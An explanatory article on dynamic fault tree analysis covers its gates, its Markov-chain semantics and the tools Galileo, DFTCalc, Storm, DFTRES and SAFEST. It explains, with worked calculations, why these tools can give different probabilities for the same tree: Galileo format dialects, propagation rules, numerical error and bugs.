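# Why dynamic fault tree tools give different numbers for the same tree

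## Dynamic fault trees, the tools that solve them and four causes of disagreement

A fault tree is a diagram, with an exact mathematical meaning, that shows how component failures can combine to make a whole system fail. Engineers at Bell Labs devised the method in the early 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, and Boeing began using it for civil aircraft a few years later. Katoen and Stoelinga's *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods* lists the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration among the bodies that have since adopted or recommended it. A dynamic fault tree extends the method to systems in which the order of failures matters. Calculating its failure probability by hand is practical only for very small trees, so engineers use programs, but two programs can return different probabilities for the same file.

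### Components, gates and the measures

The leaves of the tree are basic events, each representing the failure of one component. Gates pass failures upwards. An AND gate fails when all its inputs have failed, an OR gate when at least one has, and a voting gate when at least k of its N inputs have. The root is the top event, the system failure whose probability the engineer wants. *One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a PC that fails if its memory fails, or if both the mains power and the back-up battery fail. The PC's tree has an OR gate whose inputs are the memory and an AND gate, and the AND gate's inputs are the power and the battery. "Tree" is a slightly loose word, since one component may feed several gates.

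Each basic event usually has a failure rate λ. Most of the tools assume an exponential distribution, under which the probability that a component has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). This means a component that still works is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, which is a strong assumption for anything that wears out.

The two most important measures are unreliability, the probability that the top event occurs within the mission time, and mean time to failure, the average time until the top event. The mission time is a stated period for which the system has to work. A single component with a failure rate of 0.5 per year has an unreliability of 39% at one year and a mean time to failure of two years.

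### Gates that depend on order

With AND, OR and voting gates alone, it is enough to know which components have failed. Four further elements make a tree dynamic.

The priority-AND gate, or PAND, fails only if its inputs fail in order from left to right. Suppose a switch has to move the PC from mains power to the battery. The PC goes down if the switch is already broken when the power fails, but if the power fails first, the switch has already moved the PC to the battery and can break later without harm. Once its inputs have failed in the wrong order, a PAND gate is fail-safe, meaning that it can never fail. Conventions differ for inputs that fail at the same moment, which make an inclusive PAND fail but not an exclusive one.

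A functional dependency, or FDEP, makes other components fail at the same moment as its trigger. For example, when a fuse blows, every lamp on the circuit goes out. The FDEP acts only on the components that depend on the trigger and does not itself pass a failure up the tree.

Spare gates model replacement. The gate starts with a primary component and, when that fails, claims the next free spare from left to right, making it unavailable to other gates. The gate fails if no spare is free. The usual example is a motorbike with one spare wheel, which can replace the front or rear wheel but not both. An unused spare may age more slowly than one in use, so it has a dormancy factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies its failure rate until a gate claims it. A cold spare has a factor of 0 and cannot fail before it is claimed. A hot spare has a factor of 1 and fails at the same rate as one in use, and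 a warm spare lies in between. Papers use these terms differently. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2014) calls a spare with a factor of 1 "hot", while *DFTCalc* (Arnold, Belinfante and colleagues) calls it "warm".

The sequence enforcer allows its components to fail only in order from left to right. For instance, the metal backing of a brake pad can score the disc only after the pad has worn through. A PAND gate, by contrast, lets its components fail in any order but is triggered by only one order.

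### From a tree to a Markov chain

Most programs for dynamic fault trees translate the tree into a Markov chain, a model that moves randomly between states at fixed rates. For example, a PAND gate might have component A on the left, failing at a rate of 0.1 per year, and component B on the right, failing at 0.5 per year. Its chain has four states: both components work, only A has failed, only B has failed, and the system has failed. From the start, the chain moves to "only A" at rate 0.1 and to "only B" at rate 0.5. From "only A" it moves to system failure at rate 0.5. It never leaves "only B", because the gate is fail-safe once B has failed first.

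At time s the chain is in "only A" with probability e^(−0.5s) · (1 − e^(−0.1s)), the chance that B still works and A does not. Multiplying by 0.5 gives the rate at which probability flows into system failure, and adding up that flow from 0 to t gives the unreliability:

∫₀ᵗ 0.5 · e^(−0.5s) · (1 − e^(−0.1s)) ds = (1 − e^(−0.5t)) − (5/6) · (1 − e^(−0.6t))

At one year this comes to 0.3935 − 0.3760 = 0.0175. An AND gate over the same two components gives 0.0952 × 0.3935 = 0.0374, more than twice as much, because it also includes cases where B fails first.

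The motorbike works the same way. In the first example in the documentation of Storm, one of the programs introduced below, each road wheel fails at rate 0.5 and the spare fails at rate 1.0 in use, with a dormancy factor of 0.1. The bike leaves its starting state at a total rate of 1.1, which is 0.5 for each road wheel plus 0.1 for the spare on its rack. If a road wheel fails first, the bike runs on one original wheel and the spare, and fails at rate 1.5. If the spare fails first, the bike runs on its two original wheels and fails at rate 1.0. The mean time to failure is 1/1.1 + (1/1.1) · (1/1.5) + (0.1/1.1) · (1/1.0) = 1.606, and Storm gives the same value. The hand calculation and Storm also both give an unreliability of 0.3578 at time 1.

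Real trees are far larger. Each added component can double the number of states, and the chain needs even more where it has to record the order of past failures. Katoen and Stoelinga mention trees with hundreds of nodes whose chains have millions or even billions of states. Much of the difference between the tools' methods is in how they limit the number of states or avoid building the chain.

### Five tools

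Galileo came from the University of Virginia, and *Developing a low-cost high-quality software tool for dynamic fault-tree analysis* (Dugan, Sullivan and Coppit, 2000) describes its development. Like its forerunner DIFTree, Galileo splits a tree into independent parts. It solves the parts without dynamic gates using binary decision diagrams, compact graphs of a logical formula, and builds Markov chains only for the rest. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) reports that both programs have been unavailable for more than a decade. Old Galileo results are therefore hard to rerun, although most shared trees still use the program's text format.

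A group at the University of Twente built DFTCalc and presented it in 2013 as the successor to an earlier program called CORAL. DFTCalc turns each gate and each basic event into a small Markov model, joins these models one at a time, and shrinks the result after each step. A separate program then computes the probability. Where the tree leaves a choice open, DFTCalc can return the lowest and highest values. The university provides a web tool for running DFTCalc in a browser, and Arnold and colleagues also describe a stand-alone version for download. DFTCalc's own code has the permissive MIT licence, but it depends on CADP, a toolbox that is free only for academic use.

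Storm is a general program for analysing probabilistic models. It originated at RWTH Aachen University and has been in development since 2012 and open source since 2017. Its fault tree part, storm-dft, builds the state space of the whole tree at once. Volk, Junges and Katoen (2016), in *Advancing Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*, made this feasible by exploiting symmetries, skipping orderings that make no difference, and dropping parts of the tree that can no longer affect the outcome. On their benchmarks, the analysis ran more than a hundred times faster. Basgöze and colleagues later added Galileo's approach of using decision diagrams for some parts of the tree and Markov chains for others. Of the four programs that still run, Storm is the most visibly maintained. Version 1.14.0 came out in August 2026 with ready-made packages for several systems (Storm, 2026), and the Storm home page still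 lists dynamic fault trees among its inputs.

DFTRES, also from Twente, is a simulator that generates random histories of the system and estimates the failure probability from them. Plain simulation is impractical for a failure that happens once in a billion runs, so DFTRES uses importance sampling, as Budde, Ruijters and Stoelinga describe in *The Dynamic Fault Tree Rare Event Simulator*. It raises the failure rates artificially, simulates, and then corrects the estimate for the change. It also handles repairable components. The code is open source, but DFTRES needs a working copy of DFTCalc to read a Galileo file. January 2021 is the date of the latest version of the archived package for reproducing the published experiments, *The Dynamic Fault Tree Rare Event Simulator (experimental reproduction package)* by Budde and Ruijters (2020).

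RWTH Aachen, Twente and the company DGB Technologies released SAFEST, the commercial successor, in March 2023 (Storm, 2023). It builds on the storm-dft library and adds a graphical editor and a step-by-step simulator. Users can choose between exact analysis and, for very large trees, an approximation that builds only the most important part of the chain and returns an upper and a lower bound (Volk, Irshad and colleagues, *SAFEST*, 2023). They need a licence, which is free for academics according to course notes by the university research group ftsrg. PrimaVera, a Dutch research project on maintenance, notes that SAFEST has had few case studies so far and does not import or export the common file formats of other tools. An engineer who wants to compare it with another program may therefore have to enter the tree again, which could introduce errors.

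The five tools provide at most two independent checks, because only DFTCalc and Storm have their own translations from tree to Markov model. SAFEST runs Storm's code, DFTRES relies on DFTCalc to interpret Galileo files, and the Galileo tool itself is no longer available. The research groups behind DFTCalc and Storm also often publish together.

### Four causes of disagreement

When two programs return different numbers for one tree, they may have read different models from the file. The Galileo format has dialects. The one used by the public benchmark collection FFORT, for example, has gates and attributes that the original lacks. A program that doesn't recognise an entry may stop with an error, which is harmless, or ignore the entry and continue. For the motorbike, the correct unreliability at time 1 is 0.358. A program that ignored the dormancy factor would return 0.343 if it treated the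 spare wheel as cold, or 0.457 if it treated it as hot. Either number would be correct for the model the program had solved, but that model would differ from the one in the file.

The two programs may also hold the same tree but apply different semantics, the rules that determine which sequences of basic events cause the top event. According to Junges in *Fault Trees and Reliability Engineering*, the difficulty arose because researchers developed the gates independently, each with a local rule, and these rules interact in subtle ways. Junges and colleagues found that three choices are enough to distinguish the established semantics: the order in which a failure spreads through the tree, when an FDEP passes a failure on, and how to treat choices that the tree leaves open. For example, Ruijters and Stoelinga warn that when two spare gates need the same spare at the same moment, tools resolve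 this conflict in different ways. In a lecture, Katoen (2023) showed a small tree for which DFTCalc gave 0.0175 and Storm gave 0.3935, and attributed the difference to semantics.

Tools also disagree because their calculations are inexact. Programs solve Markov chains by numerical methods that stop at some tolerance, and simulators return estimates. Even for the motorbike, the formula gives 0.35776825, while Storm's documentation prints 0.35776817. That difference is negligible here, but the same absolute error would far exceed a true unreliability of one in a billion. Simulation errors are larger and come with a stated range, usually a 95% confidence interval. Budde and colleagues caution that these intervals can contain the true value considerably less often than 95% of the time.

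Finally, the program may have a bug. Storm's *Releases* lists a fix in version 1.6.4 for an error in handling shared spare gates "which resulted in wrong results". Anyone who analysed such a tree with an affected version could have got a wrong number that was stable to many digits, with no warning.

The distinction matters because each cause needs a different remedy. A tighter tolerance or more simulation runs will reduce only numerical and sampling error. If a program has misread the file, the two programs are solving different trees, and more computing only makes each answer more precise. If the semantics differ, both programs may be correct, and someone who knows the real system has to decide which rule describes it. A software fault remains until a programmer finds and fixes it. So a gap that closes as the tolerance tightens was probably numerical, while one that settles at a fixed size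 is a reason to check the file, the rules and the code.

It also helps that translation and arithmetic can be separated. The group ftsrg distributes a package in which DFTCalc translates the tree and Storm does the calculation, with DFTRES alongside. If changing the solver but not the translation changes the result, the semantics cannot be the cause. However, to make the package return ordinary decimal numbers, its makers had to patch DFTCalc, and the patch disabled the option for exact arithmetic. Figures labelled "DFTCalc" may therefore come from different solvers and different arithmetic, depending on the copy used.

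## Benchmark suites and what the shared files leave open

When two tools disagree, it helps to have a tree whose correct answer is already known. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2001), in *A benchmark for quantitative fault tree reliability analysis*, proposed a published collection of such trees, from which analysts could pick test cases before trusting a tool with a real application. They worked at the University of Virginia, where Galileo was developed, and used their first examples to help validate it. They wanted reasonably challenging trees from real systems, but warned that determining the correct result "may be very difficult". A person can solve a small tree by hand, but it exercises little of the program. The reference answer for a large tree usually has to come from another program, which may have faults of its own.

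Later collections put more emphasis on having many trees. RWTH Aachen University's *Fault Trees on a Diet*, the web page of a project that simplifies trees before analysing them, offers downloadable families such as HECS (short for "hypothetical example computer system"), MCS and RC. The trees in a family are versions of one design at different sizes. HECS 5_5_2_np, which Junges and colleagues used to test their translation, has 107 nodes, while the HECS-1-1 tree discussed below has 19. Fifty trees from one family may be a good test of a tool's speed, but they test how it handles gates little better than a single tree does.

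*FFORT* (2019) introduced the University of Twente's public collection of fault trees, also called FFORT (short for "Fault tree Forest"). The collection started with 202 trees from a range of industries. Each entry has the tree in Galileo format, a reference to its origin, a description, the failure rates and the results of standard analyses, such as reliability, availability and mean time to failure. Visitors can submit new trees and results. Researchers have since used the collection for timing comparisons.

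A stored result is a number that some tool returned, and it may not be the correct solution that Zhu and colleagues had in mind. To use it as a check, an analyst needs to know the tool and its version, the measure, the mission time and the error bound. For instance, two unreliabilities stored for the same tree without their mission times could appear to conflict when they were only computed for different mission times.

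FFORT now also includes attack trees, which describe the steps an attacker must take, and Boolean-driven Markov processes (BDMPs), in which triggers switch parts of the tree on and off. In one BDMP, the failure of the main power line activates a second line, and the failure of that line activates a diesel generator. The home page gives no current total. The whole collection is in a public Git repository, so anyone who cites a result can give the exact version of the file.

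The French electricity company EDF, which uses BDMPs, launched its own benchmark. *A Benchmark on Reliability of Complex Discrete Systems* (Bouissou, 2017) describes a real system, the emergency power supply of a nuclear plant, and then gives a BDMP of it with partial results. An analyst can build a separate model from the description, so this benchmark can also test the modelling step, which is already done in a finished Galileo file.

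### The Galileo format, line by line

Sullivan and Dugan (1998) describe the original format in *Galileo User's Manual & Design Overview*. They warn that the Galileo program is a research prototype and that nobody should rely on it for critical systems, but the format has remained in use long after the program.

HECS-1-1 is the worked example on FFORT's format page. Every line defines one element and ends with a semicolon. The first line, `toplevel "System";`, sets the top event. The next makes System an OR gate over the processor, memory, bus and interface. Each gate line gives the gate's name, type and inputs. For example, `"PG1" wsp "P1" "Ps";` makes PG1 a warm spare gate with P1 as its primary and Ps as its spare. PG2 has its own primary, P2, but shares the spare. The memory gate is a `3of5` voting gate, which fails when three of its five inputs have failed.

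Each basic event is defined by a name and some numbers. For example, `"Ps" lambda=1.0e-4 dorm=0.4;` gives the spare processor a failure rate of 0.0001 and a dormancy factor of 0.4. Lines after the first can appear in any order, but the order of inputs within a line matters for PAND gates, spare gates, sequence enforcers and FDEPs, where the first input is the trigger.

The file contains no mission time or unit of time. Sullivan and Dugan chose generic time units and left users to keep them consistent, so a reader can't tell from the file whether a rate of 1.0e-4 is per hour or per day. In the University of Twente's *DFTCalc Web-Tool*, users enter the mission times and the error bound separately. They can also list components that have already failed, and choose the lowest or highest probability where the tree leaves a choice open. Two people can therefore run the same file through the same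 program and get different answers. The web tool can save the tree and all these settings under a permanent link, which is a much better record than the file alone.

The original format also has attributes that are easy to overlook, such as `repl=3`, which turns one basic event into three identical copies. If three processors under an AND gate each fail at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, the probability that all three fail within 1,000 hours is 0.00086. A program that skipped the attribute would model only one processor and return 0.095.

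Coverage, written `cov`, is the probability that the system handles a component's failure as the tree describes. Some of the remaining failures are harmless glitches, and the others bring down the whole system at once, whatever redundancy the tree shows. HECS-1-1 has two redundant buses, each failing at a rate of one in a million per hour, and the probability that both fail within 1,000 hours is 0.000001. If coverage were 0.99 and the other 1% of bus failures brought down the system, the buses' contribution to the system's failure probability would rise to about 0.000021, 21 times as much.

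### FFORT's dialect and others

FFORT's format adds to the original but omits some of its features. Its list of supported attributes doesn't include coverage, replication, or the Weibull and log-normal distributions that Galileo offered for components whose failure rate changes with age. A file can therefore be valid in the original format but not in FFORT's.

Among other additions, FFORT's format allows a tree to have several roots. In the original format, elements such as FDEPs have what Sullivan and Dugan call a dummy output, which the user has to connect somewhere in the drawing even though it isn't a failure. In FFORT's format, an FDEP can be left unconnected to the top event. This makes files tidier, but a program that kept only the elements it could reach from the top event would lose the dependency.

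Another addition, the `phases` attribute, models wear. With `phases=3`, a component passes through three stages before it fails, each lasting an exponentially distributed time, so its time to failure has an Erlang distribution. A small example by Budde and colleagues includes a component with three phases and a rate of 0.0011. Without repairs, this component fails by time 1,000 with probability 0.10, but a program that ignored the phases would return 0.67.

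Repairs can make an even larger difference. Consider two redundant components that each fail at a rate of 0.0001 per hour and take ten hours to repair on average. The probability that both are ever down at once in the first 1,000 hours is 0.0002 with repairs and 0.0091 without, about 46 times as high. Budde and colleagues note that Storm does not support repairs, so it can't be used to check DFTRES on trees with repairs.

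Inspections have the least obvious syntax. The example from Budde and colleagues has an inspection of type `2insp4`. By FFORT's definition, this means that the time between inspections has two phases, each with a rate of 4, so an inspection takes place every half time unit on average. It could be misread as two inspections every four hours. Despite its name, the attribute `interval` gives the phase at which an inspector can see the wear, not a length of time. If an inspection finds any component failed or worn past that phase, repairs start on all the components it covers. Repair of a failed component therefore waits for the next inspection if the component has inspections, and starts immediately if it doesn't.

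Repairs also require a rule for when a failed PAND gate recovers, which the original format did not need. FFORT's *BDMP Input Format* has four keywords for this, so that the gate can recover when its first input, its second input, either input or both inputs are repaired. It also restricts BDMPs to exclusive PANDs. For ordinary fault trees, FFORT combines repair rates with a plain `pand` and defines when the gate fails but not when it recovers.

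Other groups have extended the format in their own ways. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) adds keywords such as `EXT_failPDF` and `EXT_repairPDF` for arbitrary distributions of failure and repair times. It also lets an unused spare follow a separate distribution, whereas the original format only multiplies the failure rate by a factor. A claim that a tool reads Galileo files therefore gives little assurance unless it specifies the dialect.

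### Lines with two readings

Two tools can accept the same file in full and still build different models from it, for example when a spare belongs to two spare gates of different types. In the original format, the type of gate determines whether an unused spare is cold, warm or hot, so sharing a spare between a cold gate and a hot gate gives the spare contradictory settings. Suppose a system has two processors in use and one spare, each failing at 0.0001 per hour in use, and goes down when all three have failed. At 1,000 hours its unreliability is 0.00059 if the spare is cold and 0.00086 if it is hot. FFORT acknowledges the ambiguity and sets a convention for its own files, but a tool written for the original format need not follow it.

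The gate type can also conflict with the dormancy factor. Budde and colleagues give an example in which the gate has the keyword for a warm spare, but both spares have a dormancy factor of 0. This makes them cold spares, and the researchers explain that they can't fail before use. A factor of 0 on a primary is harmless, though. The road wheels in Storm's motorbike file have one, but it never takes effect because the wheels are in use from the start.

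A second ambiguity arises when a basic event has both a fixed probability and a failure rate. The original format requires exactly one distribution for each event, so this combination is an error there. In FFORT's format it means that the component is vulnerable with the given probability and, if vulnerable, fails at the given rate. With `prob=0.1` and `lambda=6.0e-5`, the probability of failure by 1,000 hours is 0.1 × 0.058, or 0.0058. But an engineer might write the same line for a component that fails to start one time in ten and can also fail later. The probability would then be 0.15, about 26 times as high. A program that used only the rate would return 0.058, and one that used only the fixed probability would return 0.1.

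An event given only a fixed failure probability can also lead to different results. In FFORT's format, such an event fails at time 0 if it fails at all. If two of these events are the inputs of a PAND gate and both fail, they fail simultaneously, so the result depends on whether the gate is inclusive. If each event has a failure probability of 0.1, an inclusive PAND fails with probability 0.01 and an exclusive one never fails.

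The two format descriptions also disagree about sequence enforcers. Sullivan and Dugan treat a sequence enforcer's output as a dummy that passes on no failure, but in FFORT the enforcer fails when all its inputs have failed. If the enforcer feeds an OR gate, the same line contributes nothing to system failure under Sullivan and Dugan's rule and may contribute a lot under FFORT's. If an FDEP feeds an AND gate, the original program ignores the dummy output. FFORT defines an FDEP as never failing, so a tool that applied this definition literally would treat the AND gate as unable to fail.

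Even a careful conversion by hand can change the model. The original PAND takes only two inputs, so the manual advises users to stack PAND gates when they need more. The correct way to express "A, then B, then C" is to make a PAND over A and B the left input of another PAND, with C on the right. If a user instead puts A on the left and a PAND over B and C on the right, the inner gate fails when C does, provided B has already failed, so A only has to fail before C. This model also accepts the order B, A, C, which doubles the failure probability if the three components are identical.

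### Which features the tools support

Some trees use features that a tool doesn't support. According to Storm's *DFT Input formats*, Storm can read every element of the original format, but some elements produce an error message during analysis, which is safer than ignoring them.

Junges and colleagues compared five sets of rules for dynamic fault trees by the features they support. Galileo, DFTCalc and Storm each use a different set. The other two, an older proposal and a new one from their paper, express the tree as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as components fail.

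| Feature | Galileo | DFTCalc | Storm | Older Petri net | New Petri net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare shared by several gates | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Spare that is itself a subtree | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Primary shared by several gates | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Priority-AND gate | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Priority-OR gate | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| FDEP with a gate as its trigger | no | yes | yes | no | no |
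| Sequence enforcer over gates | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Dependency that acts only with some probability | no | no | yes | no | yes |

A priority-OR gate fails only if its leftmost input fails before all the others. A spare that is a subtree could be a reserve pump with its own power supply. A dependency that acts only with some probability could be a power surge that destroys a device four times out of five.

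The table dates from 2018, and later versions of the tools may support more features. No two columns are the same, and the three named tools have only shared spares and PAND gates in common. A tree that all three can solve must therefore avoid most of the features on which they might differ. A high rate of agreement on such trees is weak evidence that the tools would agree on, for example, a tree with subtrees as spares.

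### HECS-1-1 by hand

HECS-1-1 is small enough to solve with a calculator, and its only dynamic feature is a shared spare, which all three tools support. Taking the rates as per hour, the results for a mission of 1,000 hours are:

| Part | Fails when | Probability by 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | all three processors have failed | 0.00070 |
| Memory | three of five modules have failed | 0.00181 |
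| Bus | both buses have failed | 0.000001 |
| Interface | the hardware or the software has failed | 0.1042 |
| Whole system | any of the four parts has failed | 0.1064 |

Only the processor part needs a Markov chain. At the start, P1 and P2 each fail at 0.0001 per hour, and the unused spare fails at 0.4 times that rate, so the first failure comes at a total rate of 0.00024. If P1 or P2 fails first, its gate claims the spare, which then runs at the full rate. If the spare fails first, P1 and P2 carry on. Either way, two processors are left and both are in use, so the next failure comes at a rate of 0.0002 and the last at 0.0001. The probability of passing through all three stages by 1,000 hours is

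1 − (25/7) · e^(−0.24) + 6 · e^(−0.2) − (24/7) · e^(−0.1) = 0.00070

The other parts are simpler. A memory module has failed by 1,000 hours with probability 1 − e^(−0.06) = 0.0582, and the binomial formula gives 0.00181 for three or more out of five. The interface fails with probability 1 − e^(−0.11) = 0.1042. The four parts share no components, so the probability that the system survives is the product of their survival probabilities:

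0.99930 × 0.99819 × 0.999999 × 0.89583 = 0.8936

This gives an unreliability of 0.1064.

No two components in this tree can fail at the same moment, because the tree has no FDEPs or fixed probabilities and all its failure times are exponential. The two spare gates therefore never compete for the spare at the same instant, and the tree has no PAND gate to order simultaneous failures, so all the tools' gate rules should give the same answer. If a tool returns a value clearly different from 0.1064, the cause must be how it reads the file, its arithmetic or a bug.

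Differences in how tools read the file could explain different results here, because the printed example contains a slip. The interface line lists an input called "Hw", while the basic event further down is called "HW". FFORT's syntax rules don't specify whether names are case-sensitive. A program that ignores case returns 0.1064, while one that is case-sensitive should stop and report that "Hw" is undefined. If it instead treated an undefined input as never failing, the interface would depend on the software alone and the total would drop to 0.061. The unused "HW" event wouldn't reveal the mistake, since FFORT allows elements that are not connected to the top event. FFORT's page on attack trees repeats the listing with the same slip. Tools run on the files in the Git repository, not the web pages, so anyone who uses HECS-1-1 should check the spelling in the repository first.

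It is also worth checking that both tools have the same tree, because two "HECS" results could easily come from different systems. *Dynamic Fault Trees*, in the documentation for Storm's Python interface, stormpy, loads a file called "hecs" with 23 elements, 13 of them basic events. HECS-1-1 has 19 elements, 12 of them basic events.

Agreement on the total is weak evidence that a tool handles the dynamic gates correctly. The interface alone has a failure probability of 0.1042, so the processor part, which has the only dynamic gates in the tree, barely affects the result. If a tool doubled the processor's failure probability by mistake, the total would rise from 0.1064 to 0.1070, or by 0.6%. Treating the spare as cold would give 0.1063, and treating it as hot would give 0.1066. Analysts comparing these two totals would probably blame rounding, even though treating the spare as hot overstates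 the processor's failure probability by 23%.

Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing results for the subtrees as well as the whole tree. Galileo's report routinely listed the unreliability of each independent subtree. In a tool that accepts several roots, an analyst can get the same information by changing the first line of the file to `toplevel "Processor";` and rerunning it. The correct answer is then 0.00070, and a doubled figure would be obvious.

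## The order in which a failure spreads through the tree

The lecture figures of 0.0175 from DFTCalc and 0.3935 from Storm are for a tree with two components and two gates. Katoen (2023), in *Verification Conquers Fault Tree Analysis*, gives component A a failure rate of 0.1 and component B a rate of 0.5. Gate X is an OR over A and B. The top event Z is a PAND with X on the left and B on the right, so B feeds Z both directly and through X.

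Katoen doesn't give the letters a physical meaning, but the earlier PC example can illustrate them. Suppose the switch that moves the PC from mains to battery power also runs on the mains. Then A is the switch breaking and B is the mains failing. X means that the PC can't switch over because the switch is either broken or without power. The PC goes down if it can't switch over when the mains fails.

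The two programs agree about what happens if the switch breaks first. X fails with it, the mains fails later, and the PAND's inputs have failed from left to right. By time 1 this sequence has a probability of 0.0175, the same as for the plain PAND over A and B worked out earlier. The disagreement is about what happens if the mains fails first. The first failure comes at a total rate of 0.6 and is B's with probability 0.5/0.6, so the probability that B fails first, and does so by time 1, is

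(0.5/0.6) · (1 − e^(−0.6)) = 0.3760

If X counts as failing together with B, the PC fails in these cases too. Z then fails whenever B does, with probability 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.3935. If B's failure reaches Z while X still counts as working, Z becomes fail-safe. Z then fails only in the cases in which A fails before B, with probability 0.3935 − 0.3760 = 0.0175.

For a switch that runs on the mains, 0.3935 is the right answer, because the switch has no power at the moment the PC needs it. If the switch had a capacitor with enough energy for one last movement, the PC would survive and 0.0175 would be right. A program can't determine from the file which kind of switch the engineer had in mind.

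The ratio between the two answers is about 22 here, but it grows as the mission gets shorter. A single failure brings the system down under the first reading, while the second requires two failures in the right order. For short missions, the probabilities are therefore roughly 0.5t and 0.025t². At time 0.01 they are 0.005 and 0.0000025, a factor of 2,000. The choice of rule matters most when components rarely fail during a mission, and engineers mostly use fault trees for systems of this kind.

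### Bottom-up and arbitrary propagation

Junges and colleagues use the same tree to distinguish two ways of spreading a failure. Under bottom-up propagation, a program evaluates all of a gate's inputs before the gate itself. X is an input of Z, so the program marks X as failed before it evaluates Z, and by then both of Z's inputs have failed. Under arbitrary propagation, the program may evaluate gates in any order, so it may evaluate Z before X. Junges and colleagues attribute bottom-up propagation to Galileo and Storm, and arbitrary propagation to DFTCalc.

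Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga set out the rules behind DFTCalc in *A Rigorous, Compositional, and Extensible Framework for Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis* (2010). They point out that an ordinary Markov chain can't always represent a dynamic fault tree, because some trees allow several interpretations. Katoen's tree is one of these if the order in which the failure spreads is left open and the PAND accepts simultaneous failures. Its unreliability then ranges from 0.0175 to 0.3935.

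The kind of PAND also matters. According to Junges and colleagues, Galileo and Storm use the inclusive kind, which accepts simultaneous failures, and DFTCalc uses the exclusive kind, which doesn't. With an exclusive PAND, Katoen's tree gives 0.0175 whatever the order of propagation. If B fails first and the program updates X before Z, X and B have failed at the same moment, which an exclusive PAND doesn't accept. If the program updates Z before X, B has failed while X was still working, which is the wrong order.

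More than one rule could therefore have produced DFTCalc's 0.0175. The gate could be exclusive, or it could be inclusive with B's failure always reaching Z before X's does. The order could also be open, with the program returning the lower end of the range, since users of the University of Twente's web tool can ask for either end. The number is consistent with both Katoen's account, which attributes the difference to failure propagation and draws the PAND as inclusive, and the 2018 comparison, which classes DFTCalc's PAND as exclusive.

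In their paper on DFTCalc, Arnold and colleagues write only that a PAND fails when all its inputs fail "from left to right", and they give no rule for simultaneous failures. Their description of how the parts of the model communicate suggests an answer. Each component or gate sends a signal when it fails, and every part waiting for that signal changes state in the same step. B's signal should therefore reach X and Z together, and X can send its own signal only afterwards. On this description, Z always registers B before X, which makes it fail-safe and gives exactly 0.0175. Running the tree once for the minimum and once for the maximum would check this. A maximum of 0.3935 would mean that the gate is inclusive and the order is not fixed.

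According to Storm's input documentation, the keyword `pand` means an inclusive gate by default. Storm can also read `pand-excl`, but its analysis supports only the inclusive kind. An engineer who writes `pand` and means "strictly before" will get an inclusive gate without any warning.

### Dependencies before, after or between gates

The engineer could also model the PC's switch with a functional dependency (FDEP) instead of the OR gate X. Z would then be a PAND over A and B, and the FDEP would have B as its trigger and A as its dependent component, so that the switch fails when the mains fails. This version describes the same system as Katoen's OR version, but it depends on a different rule.

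When B fails, a program has to mark A as failed and also evaluate Z. If it forwards the failure through the FDEP first, A and B have both failed by the time it evaluates Z, so Z fails if it is an inclusive PAND. If it evaluates Z first, B has failed but A hasn't, so Z becomes fail-safe and A's later failure doesn't affect it. A program can also interleave the two steps, which allows either order. Junges and colleagues found that Galileo's rules forward dependencies first, Storm's forward them last, and DFTCalc's interleave them.

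The table gives the unreliability at time 1 under each set of rules, using the same failure rates as before. It includes a third tree in which the dependency is reversed, so A's failure causes B's.

| Tree | Galileo's rules | DFTCalc's rules | Storm's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR version: PAND over X and B | 0.3935 | 0.0175 | 0.3935 |
| FDEP version: PAND over A and B, B triggers A | 0.3935 | 0.0175 | 0.0175 |
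| Reversed: PAND over A and B, A triggers B | 0.0752 | 0 to 0.0752 | 0.0752 |

The values in the table were calculated from the published rules, not produced by the tools. Katoen's lecture gives DFTCalc and Storm output only for the OR version, and both values match the table.

In the reversed tree, Z can fail only if A fails first, which happens by time 1 with probability (0.1/0.6) · (1 − e^(−0.6)) = 0.0752. An inclusive PAND then fails whether B's failure counts as simultaneous or slightly later. An exclusive PAND fails only if the program registers A's failure at the gate before it forwards the failure to B. Interleaving allows either order, so DFTCalc's published rules give a range. The signalling that Arnold and colleagues describe again points to a single value, 0.0752, because A's signal reaches the PAND before B can send one. DFTCalc's minimum for this tree would show which description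 fits the program.

Storm's rules give the high answer for the OR version and the low answer for the FDEP version, although both trees describe the same switch. If the switch has no power of its own, the low answer understates the risk by a factor of 22. Galileo's rules give the high answer for both versions, which is correct for such a switch but would overstate the risk by the same factor for a switch with a capacitor. So none of these tools' figures can safely be used as an upper bound.

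Junges (2015), in *Simplifying Dynamic Fault Trees by Graph Rewriting*, gives a reason for treating gates and dependencies differently, as Storm does. When the last of two redundant motors fails, the pair fails at exactly that moment, because "the pair has failed" just means that both motors have failed. When a power unit's failure makes a thermal unit fail, one physical event causes another, so it is reasonable to put the effect slightly after the cause. But Junges warns that this distinction doesn't always hold in practice, because engineers sometimes use an FDEP simply to carry a failure from one part of the tree to another, in which case the delay has no physical basis.

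### The Petri net account

Junges and colleagues express all these rules in one framework by translating fault trees into Petri nets. Transitions in a Petri net move tokens between places, and each transition can fire once the right places hold tokens. When a component or gate fails, its place in the net receives a token. Transitions with a random delay represent component failures, and transitions without a delay represent the gates' responses.

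In the OR version, B's failure enables two immediate transitions, one that marks X as failed and one that marks Z as fail-safe. If the transition for X fires first, the next transition marks Z as failed, so the sequence is B, X, Z. If the fail-safe transition fires first, its token permanently prevents Z from failing, even though X fails afterwards.

Each transition has a priority, and the highest fires first. Junges and colleagues give every gate a lower priority than its inputs to get bottom-up propagation, and give all transitions the same priority to get arbitrary propagation. Galileo's rules give every FDEP a higher priority than all the gates, Storm's give every FDEP a lower priority, and DFTCalc's make no distinction. A separate setting determines what happens when transitions with equal priority compete, for example when two spare gates need the same spare.

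The framework lets two engineers who get different numbers change one priority in an otherwise identical net and see whether that explains the difference. But the rule sets differ in more than their priorities. Junges and colleagues stress that the structure of the net stays the same for all the rule sets, yet they use different templates for inclusive and exclusive PANDs. Moving from Storm's rules to DFTCalc's therefore means replacing the PAND's part of the net as well as changing the priorities.

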